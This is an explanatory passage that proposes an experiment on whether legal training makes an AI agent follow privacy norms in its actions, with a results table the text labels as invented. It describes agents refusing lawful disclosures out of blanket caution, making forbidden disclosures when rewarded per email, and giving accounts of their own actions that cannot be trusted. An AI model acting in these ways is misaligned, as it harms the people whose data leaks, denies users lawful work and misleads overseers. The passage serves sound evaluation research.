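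Training a model to judge whether actions follow a norm may not be enough to make it follow the norm itself. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated community with arbitrary rules, such as which door to leave by. A model trained only to judge whether moves were allowed never completed its task without breaking a rule, whereas a model also trained on actions did in 13.7 per cent of runs. These rules were not law, and the score also depends on navigating the simulated rooms, which training on judgments would not teach.

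A direct test of legal training could use the clinic's inbox:

1. Keep the original model and train two copies. Train one on legal cases with reasons and verdicts, and the other on the same number of questions about an unrelated subject. The second copy is necessary because, as *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports, even harmless-looking fine-tuning can weaken a model's respect for privacy.

2. Write several hundred pairs of tasks that differ in one fact, such as whether the email comes from an employer or from a doctor treating the patient. Give every task a lawful way to finish, and have lawyers confirm which disclosures the law permits. Turn the same facts into stories for the judgment test.

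3. Offer the agent a point for every email it deals with, and run the same tasks again without the points.

4. Count violations from the record of what the agent sent and to whom, and ignore its own account. People should check a sample for leaks in disguised wording. Count refusals of lawful requests and unfinished tasks as well.

These invented results show how to read the experiment:

| Model | Stories judged correctly | Forbidden disclosures made | Lawful disclosures refused |
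|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 40% | 5% |
| Trained on an unrelated subject | 75% | 41% | 5% |
| Legal training, if only its answers improve | 90% | 40% | 5% |
| Legal training, if it becomes more cautious about everything | 90% | 20% | 45% |
| Legal training, if it acts on the norm | 90% | 20% | 5% |

Counting refusals is necessary to tell the last two rows apart, because a model that withholds everything would also leak less. If the model's answers improved but its actions did not, the researchers could use the changes described earlier to find out why. They could then train another copy on completed tasks as well as verdicts, including replies that deal with the employer's email without revealing the visit.
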